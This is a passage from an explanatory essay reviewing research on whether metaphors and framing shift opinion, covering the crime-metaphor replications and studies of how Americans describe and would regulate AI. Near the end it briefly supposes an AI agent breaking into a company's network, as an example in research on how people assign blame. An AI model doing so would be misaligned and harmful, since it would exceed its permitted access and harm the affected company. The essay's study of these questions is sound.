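Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime simply a "problem". They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, using a list of five policies, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In the largest, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read that crime was a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read that it was a virus and 56% of those who read that it was a problem.

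Reading about crime did seem to change opinions, whichever word the report used. In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading. The average number of enforcement policies in their top two rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one. Part of that rise may be due to a change in the question, which was first about crime in the country's ten largest cities and then about a single city in trouble.

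The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch and community outreach, differently. People had rated it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform in 2011, but closer to reform in 2014. When they counted it as reform, they found a gap of about 5 points in the expected direction, both in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new experiment of their own.

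This defence is only partly convincing. The 2011 rating came from 35 people, and under the old classification, the combined data had shown readers of the virus report to be slightly keener on enforcement. The result is fragile because its direction depends on how researchers classify one answer. Another new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two policies, more street patrols or better schools. Of those who had read about a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who had read about a virus. If the metaphor made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

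| Experiment | People compared | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, full metaphor | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Same paper, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Same paper, one word, choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same, with the word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, original classification | 697 | 53% | 55% |
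| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In the last of these experiments, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols. Party made nearly three times as much difference as the metaphor, whereas Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that the metaphor made more difference than party. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people, nearly all of them students. The effect went in the expected direction, but it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and not even then when they included mixed answers, as the original study had. They called this a successful replication, which overstates the result.

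Across 91 experiments on political subjects, with nearly 35,000 participants, metaphors moved people's views by an average of 0.11 standard deviations compared with plain wording. This is a small effect, which would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 54%. Changing only a few words had less than half that effect, while describing a whole subject in terms of another, such as an election as a military campaign, had about twice as much. Experiments published in journals found larger effects than the others, so the true average may be lower.

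A small effect would also explain why the crime studies disagree. An experiment needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. Steen and colleagues had about 340 people for each word, and the other studies had fewer. Experiments that small will usually miss a five-point shift, and those that detect an effect will tend to overestimate it. The 18-point difference reported in 2011 is probably an overestimate of this kind.

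Facts can change opinions more than wording does. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on subjects such as pensions and welfare, found clear effects in about 30% of studies, none in 9%, and mixed results in most of the rest. In one study, a message stressing the need for pension reform reduced opposition to a later retirement age from 38.3% to 33.4%. In another, 70% of people changed their opinion of a universal basic income after learning how it would affect poverty and their own household's income.

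### What Americans call AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the public's own comparisons for AI, asked people to supply a metaphor instead of assigning them one. Cheng and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each month of data collection. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. About 11,800 metaphors remained after the researchers removed unusable answers, including some that a chatbot had probably written. They grouped most of these under 20 headings, first with software and then by hand. The headings included "tool", "brain", "thief", "god" and "synthesizer", which covered answers like a chef combining ingredients.

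They also scored how human each metaphor made AI seem by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher". A friend or a teacher scores high, and a tool or a library scores low. During the study, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The chatbots also changed over those months, so some of this shift may be people accurately describing what they used.

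People who described AI in warm, competent or human terms tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. Of the 20 headings, "god", "brain" and "thief" best predicted a person's attitude, with "thief" linked to distrust. "Tool" was not one of the three. Because human-like descriptions went with more trust, these results give little support to campaigners who want the public to be warier of AI and object to the word "tool" for making it sound harmless.

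Together, the metaphors and their scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. This is good evidence that comparisons reflect opinion, but it can't show that they cause it. An illustrator who already thinks AI companies stole her drawings will probably call AI a thief. Trust and willingness to use AI, which Cheng and colleagues measured, also differ from support for a law, since someone can trust a chatbot with a recipe and still want the government to test it.

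### Experiments that describe AI

Very few experiments have randomly assigned people a description of AI and then asked what rules they want. No published experiment seems to have told some people that AI is like a knife and others that it is like a gun or a printing press, and then compared their views on licensing or liability.

The closest evidence comes from three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The Institute advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. Some participants read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds, while the others went straight to the questions. Some messages defined AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and others added that it is not conscious as people are. One compared it to shredding data and taping the pieces back together by a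 set of rules. The questions covered policies such as compulsory audits, a new federal department for AI and, in a later survey, a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm.

According to the FrameWorks Institute's summary, the plain definition made people less likely to believe that AI is always accurate or is becoming conscious, but did not by itself persuade them that AI can be biased. The summary does not give the size of these changes.

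The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a comparison. The control group read nothing, so any difference could come simply from reading about AI, as happened when people read about crime. Many messages also argued openly for regulation. The first survey alone tested six messages on at least five sets of questions, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance even if no message had any effect.

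The Institute's interviews with the public are more relevant to the word "tool". People tended to see AI as an objective tool for making life easier, and when something went wrong they blamed the user, not the makers. This is the knife argument, and the Institute thinks it leads people to underestimate the need for regulation. Yet the Institute advises presenting AI as a tool that people design, because this reminds the audience that designers make choices. The word can apparently support either view, as can Pitt's argument about neutral tools. No experiment has yet tested the two meanings separately.

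Brodeur, Cook and Valenta measured support for regulation directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). In a preregistered experiment, they showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This is better evidence that words can shift opinions on AI policy, but the messages made claims about AI without comparing it to anything.

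The best evidence on blame comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In one experiment, about 160 people judged how far a human user, a language model and the "agentic tool" that acted for it had each caused a harmful outcome. The agentic tool scored 68, the language model 60 and the human 57. These overall differences were not statistically significant, but how people divided blame depended heavily on whether the AI in the story had little agency or a moderate amount. That effect explained about half of the variation in blame that other factors did not explain, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

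The experiment varied how much the AI did in the story, not what it was called, so it suggests that autonomy matters to ordinary people when they assign blame, as it did to Pope Francis. If so, a report of an agent breaking into a company's network might change opinions more than a slogan about knives. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like language by itself moves responsibility away from developers and institutions. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that keeps the events the same and changes only the words.

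Researchers could properly test the tool comparisons without much difficulty. They could give everyone the same facts about AI, opening with a comparison to a knife, a comparison to a gun or no comparison, and then ask about specific rules. They would need about 4,700 people to detect a five-point shift, fewer than FrameWorks surveyed. They should also question the participants again after a few weeks, because an effect that fades before anyone votes or writes to a legislator has little bearing on the law.

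### Lawmakers

Even if comparisons move public opinion by a few points, lawmakers might not respond. The closest experiment with lawmakers measured how much American state legislators engaged with material on AI policy. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did. Arguments about economic competition and about ethics did equally well, in both parties. But the experiment did not test comparisons, and engagement with a message about AI does not show how a legislator will vote.

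Historical cases are suggestive but hard to interpret. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention the "war on drugs" that Ronald Reagan declared in the 1980s, after which lawmakers imposed longer sentences and the American imprisonment rate more than quadrupled. But a president who already wanted longer sentences would have had good reason to call his policy a war. Similarly, Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was close to Ng's, but he could have reached it without hearing Ng's comparison to electric motors. Maas's warning that metaphors could determine the shape of AI policy is reasonable, but no experiment has tested it.

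Courts leave a better record because judges have to give reasons. The published reasons include the photocopying shop in the Cablevision ruling and the newspaper headline in the Munich ruling. Even so, a judge may decide the result first and look for a comparison afterwards.

A comparison affects the law most clearly when lawmakers write it into a definition, because the definition applies whether or not people accept the comparison. American officials required export licences for encryption because the law listed it with weapons, whatever programmers thought of that classification. The Durbin and Hawley bill would likewise make AI a product in law, even if jurors thought of chatbots as friends.
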